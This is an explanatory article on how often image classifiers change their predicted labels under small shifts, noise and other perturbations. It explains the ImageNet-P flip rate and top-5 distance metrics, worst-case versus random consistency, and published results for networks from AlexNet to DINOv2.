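# How often image classifiers change their predictions under small input perturbations: measurement and training methods

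## What a changed prediction is and why it is measured

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list. Modern classifiers do this well on standard test sets, yet a change too small for a person to notice can change the label. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, placed a photograph of a Kuvasz, a large white dog, inside a larger frame and slid the photograph vertically. At some positions, moving it by as little as one pixel made the network's score for the correct breed drop sharply. The label changes once that score falls below another class's score.

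A flip occurs when a classifier gives different labels to two versions of the same image. Since 2018, researchers have tried to measure how often flips happen and to find training methods that make them rarer.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier computes one number, a score, for every class on its list. Most classifiers then turn the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

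$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

which makes every value positive and makes the values add up to one. The class with the highest score is the top-1 prediction, and this is what people usually mean by "the label". The five highest-scoring classes form the top-5 prediction, which is useful where several names could fairly describe a picture.

A hypothetical classifier scores an image 4.1 for Kuvasz, 4.0 for Great Pyrenees and 1.0 for golden retriever, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 51%, 46% and 2%. If a small shift of the image lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the predicted label flips to Great Pyrenees, although the computation has barely changed. If the Kuvasz score had started at 8, it could have dropped by 3, lowering its probability from about 98% to 72%, without flipping the label. Counting flips is therefore a coarse measure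 of how much the output changes, but it records changes in the label, which is the part most users act on.

Most of the measurements use ImageNet or CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes, and researchers test on its 50,000 validation images, which they keep out of training. The standard procedure is to scale each image to 256 by 256 pixels and crop it to 224 by 224. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. A model's clean error is the share of unperturbed test images that it gets wrong.

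A convolutional network slides small filters of learned weights across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. If the image shifts, the map of responses shifts with it, and if the network then averages each map over all positions, the result should not depend on where the object is. People therefore long assumed that small shifts leave the output unchanged, as Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) recall in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. The assumption is false, largely because the networks also downsample their maps, keeping only the values at points on a fixed grid. The convolutional networks most often used as reference points are AlexNet (2012) and the 50-layer ResNet-50 (2015). Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, list their error rates on unperturbed ImageNet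 images as 43.5% and 23.9%, respectively.

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then update every token with a weighted mix of the others. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) points out that shifting the image changes the patches because the patch grid stays fixed.

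The three networks that Azulay and Weiss tested were sensitive to small shifts even though all of them were trained with data augmentation. In this method, which is usually part of training, engineers add altered copies of the training images, such as random crops and mirror images, with the same labels. Random cropping might be expected to remove the sensitivity because it presents the same object at slightly different positions.

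### Perturbation robustness

A perturbation is a small change to an image that no adversary has chosen and that leaves the correct label as it was: a shift by a pixel, say, or a trace of noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich consider a classifier $f$, images $x$ with true labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of perturbation functions $\varepsilon$, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world. They define perturbation robustness as

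$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{E}}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x))\big].$$

A classifier's stability can be measured as the probability that it gives a randomly drawn image the same label with and without a randomly drawn perturbation. One minus this quantity is the probability of a flip, which the ImageNet-P benchmark estimates from sequences of slightly altered images. Ideally, perturbations would be drawn as often as they occur in the real world, but nobody has a good estimate of how often a camera moves by one pixel compared with how often the light dims a little. In practice, the test designer picks a list of perturbations, and the result depends on that list.

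Corruption robustness looks similar on paper:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

Here $c$ is a corruption, a stronger degradation such as fog or blur, and the formula gives the average accuracy over degraded images. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) also requires that the training data contain none of the test corruptions. Adversarial robustness is the worst-case accuracy when an attacker may change each image's pixel values by an amount $\delta$, which is designed to fool that particular classifier and kept below a small size limit.

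Both of these measures compare the classifier's output with the true label $y$, whereas perturbation robustness compares it with $f(x)$, the classifier's output on the unperturbed image.

A classifier that outputs "dog" for every image has a perturbation robustness of 1, a perfect score, because $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$ for every image and every perturbation. If "dog" is one of 1,000 equally common classes in the test set, the classifier's accuracy is 1/1,000. Its corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are also 1/1,000, because no corruption or $\delta$ can change its output. Perturbation robustness is the only one of the three robustness measures that doesn't use the correct label $y$, so a useless classifier can still get a perfect score on it.

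Consistency, the share of image pairs on which the prediction stays the same, does not depend on the true labels $y$, so an engineer can measure it on unlabelled photographs from the field. However, it means little by itself. A model that labels every wolf "husky" is perfectly consistent on wolf images but always wrong, and a change from a wrong label to the right one lowers consistency as much as the reverse. Any report of consistency therefore needs to include accuracy as well.

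Accuracy does not show how often predictions change either. A model with almost no errors can change few of its predictions, but at the error rates of real classifiers, two sets of predictions can have the same accuracy and still differ on many images. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) saved the same raw phone photographs in four file formats (JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF), which look almost identical to the naked eye, and ran one fixed network on all of them. Accuracy stayed between 53.9% and 55.2%, but for 9.66% of the photographs the network was right in at least one format and wrong in another. Their measure, called instability, uses true labels and omits changes from one wrong label to another, so the full share of photographs with changed predictions is at least 9.66%.

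The same cancellation occurs in newer systems. *TIVS* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters reordered the image tokens inside a language model that also takes images as input, without changing the picture itself. The model scored 78.1% on 64 yes-or-no questions both before and after the reordering, but four answers changed. Because each question had only two possible answers, two must have gone from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

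### Early evidence: jagged predictions

The idea that convolutional networks should ignore small shifts goes back to the 1980s, when Kunihiko Fukushima described their forerunner, the neocognitron, as unaffected by changes in a pattern's position. Azulay and Weiss tested the idea on three networks of increasing depth and accuracy: VGG16 (16 layers, 71.5% top-1 accuracy), ResNet-50 (75.9%) and InceptionResNetV2 (134 layers, 80.4%). They drew 200 images at random from the ImageNet validation set, embedded each in a larger image, filled in the surroundings with simple inpainting, and varied the embedded image's vertical position step by step.

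For many images, the probability of the correct class jumped abruptly as the position changed, whereas it would have stayed level if the networks ignored position. Azulay and Weiss defined "jaggedness" as the number of times a one-pixel shift moves the correct class into or out of the top five. About 28% of the images had jagged outputs. The deeper networks were more jagged than VGG16, although they were also more accurate.

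The 28% is a share of images, each followed over a series of positions, not the chance that a given one-pixel shift changes the output. Jaggedness needs the true label because it tracks whether the correct class is among the top five predictions. Unlike a flip count, it ignores a change of the top label if the correct class stays in the top five, and it can register a change when the top label stays the same. The evidence for a link with depth comes from three networks that also differ in many other ways.

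To test whether the resizing and the artificial surroundings had caused the jumps, Azulay and Weiss repeated the experiment with different crops of the original photograph. Each crop contained the whole object and needed no inpainting. A large fraction of the images still had unstable predictions, and the predictions of the more modern networks were again more jagged. Predictions also changed suddenly when they enlarged a picture of a lotion bottle very slightly, and between frames of a BBC film in which a polar bear barely moves.

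In the journal version, published under the same title, Azulay and Weiss (2019) also measured how often the top-1 label changes, which is much closer to a flip count. When the embedded image was near 220 pixels, about the size used in training, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the prediction roughly 10% of the time. When the image was shrunk to about 100 pixels, the figure for the modern networks rose to roughly 30%. A flip rate therefore depends on both the model and the images, and it is higher for images that look unlike the training images.

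Small changes in scale, like shifts, can change a classifier's prediction. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet-P sequences in which the scale of the picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and found that its top-1 label changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Newer models change their predictions less often than older ones, but small shifts still affect them. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop window by one pixel on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The predicted label stayed the same 94.5% of the time for ResNet-50 and 97.6% for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on many unlabelled images. In one example, DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" changes drastically as the window slides a few pixels sideways across a photograph. They also used DINOv2's internal representation, the list of numbers from which the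 label is computed, to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. After a one-pixel shift, the search returned the same picture only 84.8% of the time, so a model's representation can be much less stable than its label.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested two sizes of another transformer, XCiT, under random cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The smaller model kept its label on 83.7% of the images and the larger on 91.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Shifman and Weiss, who used a different kind of shift.

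### Where flips matter in use

Video is the clearest case because a camera records many nearly identical images per second, and a system such as a self-driving car may have to act on any one of them. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) paired one frame from each of 3,139 videos with up to ten frames before and after it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Neighbouring frames can look different when objects or cameras move fast, so four trained reviewers compared the pairs and removed about a fifth of them for visible differences or wrong labels.

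On the remaining frames, Shankar and colleagues compared accuracy on the central frame with a stricter measure that counts a group as correct only if the model labels every frame in it correctly. The median drop across their models was 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other. So in at least 10 to 16 of every 100 clips, a typical model labeled the central frame correctly but a nearly identical frame incorrectly. The human review makes this stronger evidence than earlier video tests, where a real change in the scene could explain the error.

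Predictions also change between repeated photographs of the same scene. Cidon and colleagues took two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart with a phone that nobody touched in between. MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". They then mounted five phone models in front of a screen in a darkened room and photographed the same displayed images with each. Accuracy was similar on all five, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the images the network labelled one phone's picture correctly and another's incorrectly. Its confidence was low on most of these images, which is consistent with two nearly tied scores. On a smaller group, its confidence was very high for one phone's picture and low for another's, which does not fit that explanation.

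Hendrycks and Dietterich give two further reasons. Erratic predictions undermine users' trust, and they can mislead methods that explain a classifier's decision by altering the image step by step. For instance, a method may blur one region at a time and attribute the label to the region whose blurring lowers the score most. If the score also jumps under changes unrelated to the object, the method can pick the wrong region. Both reasons are plausible, but Hendrycks and Dietterich did not measure either effect.

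## How ImageNet-P counts prediction flips

The definition of perturbation robustness does not specify which perturbations to apply or which versions of an image to compare. ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, specifies both. It consists of short image sequences, each made from one ImageNet validation photograph, and formulas that compute a score from the labels a classifier gives those images.

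### The image sequences

The benchmark has ten perturbation types. Two are noise: Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light, and shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light. Two are blurs, one imitating a camera that moves quickly and the other a camera that moves rapidly towards the object. Snow and brightness imitate changes in weather and daylight. Translation, rotation, tilt and scaling change the picture's geometry, with tilt imitating a slight change of viewpoint.

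Each validation image has one sequence for each perturbation type. A sequence has more than 30 frames, and the calculations below assume 31, the number in Hendrycks and Dietterich's printed brightness and tilt examples. A 31-frame sequence gives 30 comparisons, so the 50,000 validation images give 1.5 million comparisons for each perturbation type. To keep the test manageable, Hendrycks and Dietterich included only ten types, compared with fifteen in ImageNet-C, the companion benchmark for corruptions.

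In eight of the types, the change builds up because each frame is a slightly perturbed copy of the one before it. In a translation sequence, for instance, the picture slides from right to left by one pixel per frame. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, but by the last frame the picture has visibly moved, by 30 pixels. The steps are small enough that even the late frames still resemble ordinary photographs. In the two noise types, by contrast, the first frame is the clean photograph and every later frame is that photograph with a little noise added, so the last frame is no noisier than the second.

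Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the sequences as MP4 videos so that every researcher can test on identical images. Video compression normally discards some detail, so neighbouring frames may also differ by slight compression artefacts. ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so they have compression artefacts too.

ImageNet-P has smaller editions for quicker experiments. CIFAR-10-P and CIFAR-100-P apply the same ten perturbation types to the CIFAR test images, and Tiny ImageNet-P has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Wang and colleagues give the ten types correctly for the CIFAR editions, but the ImageNet-P entry in their dataset overview mistakenly repeats a list of 19 corruptions.

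Researchers may train on ImageNet and any other images, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ten test perturbations and ask anyone who does so to say so clearly. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one kind of blur does not necessarily perform well on another, so a model trained on the test perturbations could score well without being stable in general. For tuning, the benchmark provides separate validation perturbations, such as spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens.

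The rule against training on the benchmark's perturbations makes an exception for random cropping, which overlaps with translation, because nearly everyone uses it. A low score on translation is therefore weaker evidence of stability under unfamiliar changes than a low score on snow.

### Flip probability

For a classifier $f$ and a perturbation type $p$, the flip probability (FP) is the share of neighbouring frames whose top labels differ:

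$$\mathrm{FP}_p^f = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : j \ge 2 \text{ and } f(x_{i,j}) \neq f(x_{i,j-1})\}}{m(n-1)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of sequences, $n$ is the number of frames in each, and $x_{i,j}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$. The symbol $\#$ means "the number of", so the numerator is the number of flips and the denominator is the total number of comparisons.

The frames of a noise sequence have no natural order, so comparing neighbours would make little sense. For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare every later frame with the clean first frame:

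$$\mathrm{FP}_p^f = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : j \ge 2 \text{ and } f(x_{i,j}) \neq f(x_{i,1})\}}{m(n-1)}.$$

The two formulas can give very different scores to the same list of labels, as four invented sequences with labels A and B show.

| Labels on the 31 frames | Neighbouring frames compared | Every frame compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| A once, then B thirty times | 1/30 | 1 |
| A fifteen times, then B sixteen times | 1/30 | 16/30 |
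| A throughout, except for one B in the middle | 2/30 | 1/30 |
| A and B in alternation | 1 | 15/30 |

In a brightness or translation sequence, ImageNet-P compares each frame only with the one before it. A label that changes once and never changes back gives a score of 1/30, about 3.3%, whether the change comes at the second frame or the last. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether one frame or thirty have a different label from the original photograph, or whether the new label is correct. A label that alternates at every frame gives a score thirty times as high, although about half of the frames still have the original label.

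Flip probability therefore penalises flicker far more than drift. It is useful for measuring how often a label jumps back and forth in a video, but less useful for checking whether the classifier still gives the original label after the picture has moved by 20 pixels.

In a noise sequence, ImageNet-P compares each noisy frame only with the clean first frame. If all thirty noisy frames get labels different from the clean frame's, the score is 1, the worst possible, whether those thirty labels are all the same or all different. For noise, flip probability therefore measures how often slight noise changes the label from the clean one, not how much the noisy frames disagree with each other.

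Averaging over sequences also removes information about how the flips are distributed among images. A classifier can have a flip probability of 10% because it changes its label three times in every sequence, or because it changes its label at every frame for a tenth of the images and never for the rest. An engineer who wants to send doubtful images to a human reviewer would need the flip counts for individual images to tell these cases apart.

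As classifiers improve, comparing neighbouring frames may become too easy a test. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore provide code that compares each frame with the one two steps ahead, as well as sequences with stronger noise. In a 31-frame sequence, the two-step option gives 29 comparisons. A lasting change in the middle of the sequence scores 2/29, because two of the compared pairs span it. Predictions that alternate between two labels at every frame, the worst case under the standard formula, score 0, because frames two steps apart always have the same label. The two-step score can thus be higher or lower than the standard one, and the two should not appear in the same ranking.

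ImageNet-P counts changes in the predicted label instead of measuring how far the class probabilities move from frame to frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose this approach because models differ in calibration, which is how well a model's predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. A network that tends to output extreme probabilities could show larger shifts than one that outputs moderate probabilities, even if both changed labels equally often.

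### Flip rate and the division by AlexNet

The ten perturbation types are not equally hard. AlexNet changes its label in 4.89% of brightness comparisons and in 30.06% of shot-noise comparisons. Such differences depend partly on the step size that the designers happened to choose, since a bigger jump in brightness between frames would presumably cause more flips in any network. To put the types on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's flip probability by AlexNet's for the same type, which gives the flip rate (FR). The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten types:

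$$\mathrm{FR}_p^f = \frac{\mathrm{FP}_p^f}{\mathrm{FP}_p^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mFR}^f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{p} \mathrm{FR}_p^f.$$

Papers usually state both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Lower is more stable.

An mFR of 58 is easy to misread, because it does not mean that the label changes 58% of the time. Fortunately, Hendrycks and Dietterich publish AlexNet's flip probability for every type, so anyone can convert a model's flip rates back by multiplication. For ResNet-50 the conversion looks like this, with all values in percent:

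| Perturbation | AlexNet's FP | ResNet-50's FR | ResNet-50's FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65 | 59 | 14.0 |
| Shot noise | 30.06 | 58 | 17.4 |
| Motion blur | 9.30 | 64 | 6.0 |
| Zoom blur | 5.94 | 72 | 4.3 |
| Snow | 11.93 | 63 | 7.5 |
| Brightness | 4.89 | 62 | 3.0 |
| Translation | 11.01 | 44 | 4.8 |
| Rotation | 13.10 | 52 | 6.8 |
| Tilt | 7.05 | 57 | 4.0 |
| Scaling | 23.53 | 48 | 11.3 |
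| Mean | 14.05 | 58.0 | 7.9 |

So ResNet-50's label flips in about 7.9% of comparisons, or in 2.4 of the 30 comparisons in an average sequence.

The mFR is an average of ten ratios, which generally differs from the ratio of the two averages. In the bottom row, ResNet-50's mFR is 58.0%, while the ratio of its average flip probability to AlexNet's is 7.9/14.05, or about 56%. The gap is small because ResNet-50 improves on AlexNet by broadly similar factors for every perturbation type. It is larger for SqueezeNet, a very small network with flip rates of 147 and 140 on the two noise types and close to 100 on most of the others. SqueezeNet's mFR is 112.6, but its average flip probability is about 118% of AlexNet's.

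The division also determines how much a single flip counts. One more flip per 100 brightness comparisons raises the brightness flip rate by 1/4.89, or about 20 points, and the mFR by about 2 points. One more flip per 100 shot-noise comparisons raises the mFR by only a third of a point. A brightness flip therefore counts about six times as much as a shot-noise flip, only because AlexNet rarely changes its prediction when the brightness changes.

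Suppose one model halves AlexNet's flips under brightness changes and matches AlexNet on the other nine perturbation types, while a second model halves them only under shot noise. Both have an mFR of 95, but the first eliminates 2.4 flips per 100 brightness comparisons and the second eliminates 15 per 100 shot noise comparisons. A plain average of the flip probabilities would rank the second model ahead.

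The best argument for dividing by AlexNet's flip probability is that the step sizes are arbitrary. If the designers had doubled the brightness step, AlexNet and ResNet-50 would probably both flip more often, and their ratio would change less than either number. A plain average is biased too, because it gives more weight to perturbations that cause more flips. Shot noise, Gaussian noise and scaling make up 55% of the sum of AlexNet's ten flip probabilities, so a method that reduced flips only for those three would look very good.

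However, the weights come from a single 2012 network, whose flip rates are unrelated to how often real cameras encounter noise or fading light. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark, about the equivalent error score on ImageNet-C, that any baseline will do, even one with a 100% error rate, which amounts to not dividing. Any baseline does give a usable scale, but changing the baseline changes the weights, and this can change which of two models scores better. The safest practice is to publish all ten flip rates so that readers can compute the weighted or unweighted average.

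### Different scores under similar names

Some researchers skip the division. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 network designs, trained under matched settings as far as possible, and reported the plain mean of the ten flip probabilities, negated so that higher is better. Its value of −0.099 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, means that 9.9% of comparisons flipped. Converting this value to an mFR requires the ten separate flip probabilities.

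*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports the mFR for ImageNet-P and the plain mean, called mean flip probability (mFP), for CIFAR-10-P. Four networks with standard training had an average mFP of 4.3% on CIFAR-10-P, lower than ResNet-50's 7.9% on ImageNet-P. This does not show that the CIFAR networks are more stable, because the images and perturbation steps differ, and with ten classes instead of 1,000 there are far fewer similar labels to flip to.

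Other papers use mFP for different quantities. Wang and colleagues and *NoisyMix* (2022) use it for values divided by AlexNet's, and *NoisyMix* also gives a second figure that excludes the noise perturbations. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) uses it for a plain mean over four perturbation types: translation, rotation, tilt and scaling.

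A network's score depends heavily on whether its flip rates are divided by AlexNet's and on which perturbation types are averaged. From the original results, ResNet-50 scores 58.0 when normalised by AlexNet, 7.9% as a plain mean over all ten types, and 6.7% as a plain mean over the four geometric ones. Leaving out noise barely changes ResNet-50's normalised score, from 58.0 to 57.8, but lowers SqueezeNet's from 112.6 to 104.9. Even AlexNet's plain mean is only 14%, so readers can be fairly sure that an mFP of 40 or 50 for a modern network is normalised.

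Small differences in mFR mean little, even under one convention. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an mFR of 57.2 for a ResNet-50 they had trained in the ordinary way, compared with 58.0 in the original paper for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error of 23.9%. That 0.8-point gap arose without any method intended to reduce flips, yet it is nearly as large as the one-point gain that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for stability training, an early method that penalises changed outputs. A new method should therefore be compared with a baseline from the same training setup, and a gain of about one point from a single training run is weak evidence that the method works.

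### Top-5 distance

Some applications show the user several suggestions instead of one label. For these, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a second measure, the top-5 distance, which is 0 if the five most likely classes stay the same and in the same order. Take two versions of an image, and let $\sigma(i)$ be the rank in the second version of the class that ranked $i$-th in the first. In a shorter but equivalent form of their definition, the distance is

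$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big|\, i - \min(\sigma(i), 6) \,\big|.$$

Each term counts how many places a class moves, but the count stops once the class drops to sixth place. For example, if the first class falls to third place, it moves two places and the two classes that pass it move one place each, so the distance is 4. Hendrycks and Dietterich give this and several other examples, which the following table describes in words.

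| What happens to the ranking | First values of $\sigma$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 |
| The fifth and sixth classes swap | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5 | 1 |
| The seventh class rises to fifth place | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 5 | 1 |
| The first and second classes swap | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 |
| The sixth class rises to fourth place | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4 | 2 |
| The first class falls to third place | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
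| The last class of all jumps to first place | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| The top five reverse their order | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6 | 12 |

As with the flip rate, one averages the distance over pairs of neighbouring frames, or over comparisons with the clean frame for noise, then divides by AlexNet's average for the same perturbation type. The mean of the ten results is the mean top-5 distance (mT5D).

The measure tracks only the classes in the first image's top five, so its value depends on the direction of the comparison. If the sixth class rises to fourth place, the score is 2, as in the table, but if the fourth class falls to sixth, the score is 3. More importantly, the measure gives no special weight to first place. Swapping the first and second classes, which is a flip, scores 2, the same as swapping the fourth and fifth, which most users would never notice.

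Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest an alternative for cases where all 1,000 classes matter but the top ones matter most. It gives rank $i$ the weight $w_i = 1/i$ and uses

$$d' = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} w_i \,\big| w_i - w_{\sigma(i)} \big|.$$

This formula assigns a penalty of 0.75 for swapping the first two classes and 0.0225 for swapping the fourth and fifth, about 33 times less. The standard benchmark scores do not use this formula.

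AlexNet's unnormalised top-5 distances range from 1.19 for brightness to 5.76 for shot noise, with a mean of 2.9. ResNet-50's mean, converted in the same way as its flip rates, is about 2.2, equivalent to slightly more than one swap of neighbouring classes per comparison. ResNet-50 has 44% fewer flips than AlexNet, but its top-five lists change only 23% less.

A likely reason is that the lower places are often nearly tied. If a network assigns its top class a probability of 98%, the other 999 classes share the remaining 2%, and a tiny change in scores can reorder them. First place can therefore become much more stable even if the other four places in the top five do not.

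### The first architecture results

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested seven standard networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. In the table, "BN" stands for batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values and was originally meant to speed up training. The mean flip probabilities come from the same multiplication as before.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mFR | Mean FP (%) | mT5D |
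|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 14.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 112.6 | 16.6 | 112.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 74.9 | 10.7 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 72.8 | 10.0 | 87.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 66.9 | 9.3 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 25.8 | 65.1 | 8.8 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 58.0 | 7.9 | 78.3 |

More accurate networks mostly flip less often. The exception is SqueezeNet, which makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet but flips more often, mainly because of noise. Even the best of the seven networks is far from stable, although larger networks in the same paper reached an mFR as low as 43.2.

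Scaling is the hardest geometric change. ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6% under scaling, or almost five label changes in a 31-frame sequence. Its top-5 distance on these sequences is 3.6, close to what it would be if the first class dropped to third place at every step. AlexNet does worse, changing its label about seven times per sequence.

A classifier that is more accurate on corrupted images is not always more stable under perturbations. ResNet-18 does better than VGG-19 on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, with an average error relative to AlexNet's of 84.7%, compared with 88.9% for VGG-19. But ResNet-18 does worse on ImageNet-P, where it has the higher mFR.

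The individual perturbation types can differ in the same way. ResNet-50 flips less than VGG-19 on nine of the ten types, often by a wide margin, but slightly more under translation (a flip rate of 44 against 41). The translation result agrees with Azulay and Weiss, who found newer networks more sensitive to small shifts than the older VGG16, but the other nine types show that their finding does not extend to perturbations in general. Shift consistency ranks networks by translation alone, so its ranking can differ from a ranking by mFR.

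The two ImageNet-P measures give opposite results for batch normalisation. Adding it to VGG-19 improves the mean flip rate (mFR) from 66.9 to 65.1 but worsens the mean top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5. Results for the separate perturbation types partly explain the difference. The flip rate falls by 8 points on Gaussian noise and 10 on shot noise, but rises by 4 on translation and by 2 each on rotation and scaling. The top-5 distance improves less on noise and worsens on seven of the ten types, including by 8 points on translation. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations, which is correct for the top-5 distance but not for the mFR.

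The flip score and the top-5 distance diverge much more in later measurements. Wang and colleagues tested a newer ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 80.1%, about four points above the original. Its normalised flip score is 48.1, ten points better than the original's 58.0, but its mean top-5 distance is 95.4, far worse than the original's 78.3 and almost as bad as AlexNet's. In the same tests, ResNeXt-50, a network of similar size that splits its layers into parallel branches, had a nearly identical flip score of 48.2 but a mean top-5 distance of only 80.2. The newer ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 would therefore be about equally stable in a product that displays a single label, but ResNeXt-50 would be more stable in one that displays five suggestions.

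## Random, worst-case and repeated tests of the same image

An ImageNet-P score does not show whether flips are spread over many images or confined to a few. To find out, a tester needs to try several perturbed versions of each image and group the results by image. The tester can then calculate three different figures from the same trials.

### Three counts from one set of trials

Suppose a tester applies $k$ perturbations $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_k$ to each of $N$ images and compares every perturbed version with the original. The share of comparisons that flip is

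$$F = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\varepsilon_j(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random consistency is $1-F$, the chance that a randomly drawn image keeps its label under one randomly drawn perturbation. Most papers mean this when they write "consistency".

Worst-case consistency is the share of images that keep their label under all $k$ perturbations:

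$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(\varepsilon_j(x_i)) = f(x_i)\big].$$

A single flip makes the minimum 0, so an image that flips once counts the same as one that flips every time.

The third count, $V$, is the share of images that flip at least once in repeated trials. It equals $1-W$ if the trials cover the whole set of perturbations, but it can be smaller if they cover only some of them, because an untried perturbation might have caused a flip. Adding trials can raise $V$ but never lower it, so $V$ is hard to interpret without the number of trials per image.

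For example, 100 images with eight shifts each give 800 comparisons. If 40 of these flip, $F$ is 5% wherever the flips fall. But $V$ is 5% if five images flip under every shift, and 40% if forty images flip once each. In general,

$$F \le V \le kF,$$

because each affected image contributes at least one flip and at most $k$.

Papers use different names for these measures. Shifman and Weiss call worst-case consistency "adversarial robustness", imagining an adversary who picks the most harmful shift. This adversary can only choose from a short list of shifts, a much weaker attack than designing a pixel pattern against a particular network. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) uses "adversarial accuracy" for a stricter measure, the share of images that get the correct label under every shift. An image that gets the same wrong label under every shift counts toward worst-case consistency but not toward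 adversarial accuracy.

The difference is large in practice. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, correctly classified 82.1% of ImageNet images when they were unshifted and 76.6% under every one of the 961 shifts in a 31-by-31 grid. Most of the remaining 23.4% were misclassified before any shift, so that figure is not the share of images whose predictions flip.

### Cyclic shifts and crop shifts

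A cyclic shift moves pixels that leave one edge of the image to the opposite edge, so the shifted image contains the same pixels as the original. This makes it possible to prove that some networks never change their label under cyclic shifts. However, wrapping also puts the left edge of the scene next to the right edge, which cameras don't do.

For a crop shift, the tester moves the crop window within a larger picture. One column of pixels disappears and a new one enters on the other side, much as when a camera turns slightly. Shifman and Weiss prefer crop shifts for this reason. However, the content changes, so a large enough shift can push the object out of view.

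A classifier whose predictions never change under cyclic shifts can still change them under crop shifts. Shifman and Weiss tested one such classifier, the modified network from *Alias-Free Convnets*, and found that a one-pixel crop shift could change its predicted label for 2.7% of the images.

The type of shift can also change which network looks best. Michaeli and Soudry measured worst-case accuracy for four ordinary transformers: a standard vision transformer (ViT), XCiT, Swin and CvT. The standard ViT lost the most accuracy under crop shifts of up to six pixels, but did better than the other three when the images moved by fractions of a pixel. It was at least three times as large as the others, so the comparison does not show which feature of the design is responsible.

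### One-pixel shifts on 1,000 ImageNet images

Shifman and Weiss drew their 1,000 images at random from those whose main object stays inside every possible crop window, so changes in prediction cannot result from the object leaving the frame.

They tested both the predicted label and the nearest neighbour, which is the picture, out of 1,300 of the same class, with the closest internal representation. The neighbour test matters because engineers often use these representations for tasks other than labelling. The table gives the results for one-pixel shifts, in percent. ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-L are small and large versions of the same design, and OpenCLIP is a network trained on two billion image-caption pairs.

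| Model | Same label, random shift | Same label, every shift | Same neighbour, random shift | Same neighbour, every shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50 | 86.45 | 75.96 | 46.33 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.10 | 89.79 | 83.09 | 59.16 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92 | 94.35 | 86.33 | 65.58 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.44 | 85.37 | 81.98 | 57.01 |
| DINOv2 | 97.60 | 93.45 | 84.77 | 62.42 |

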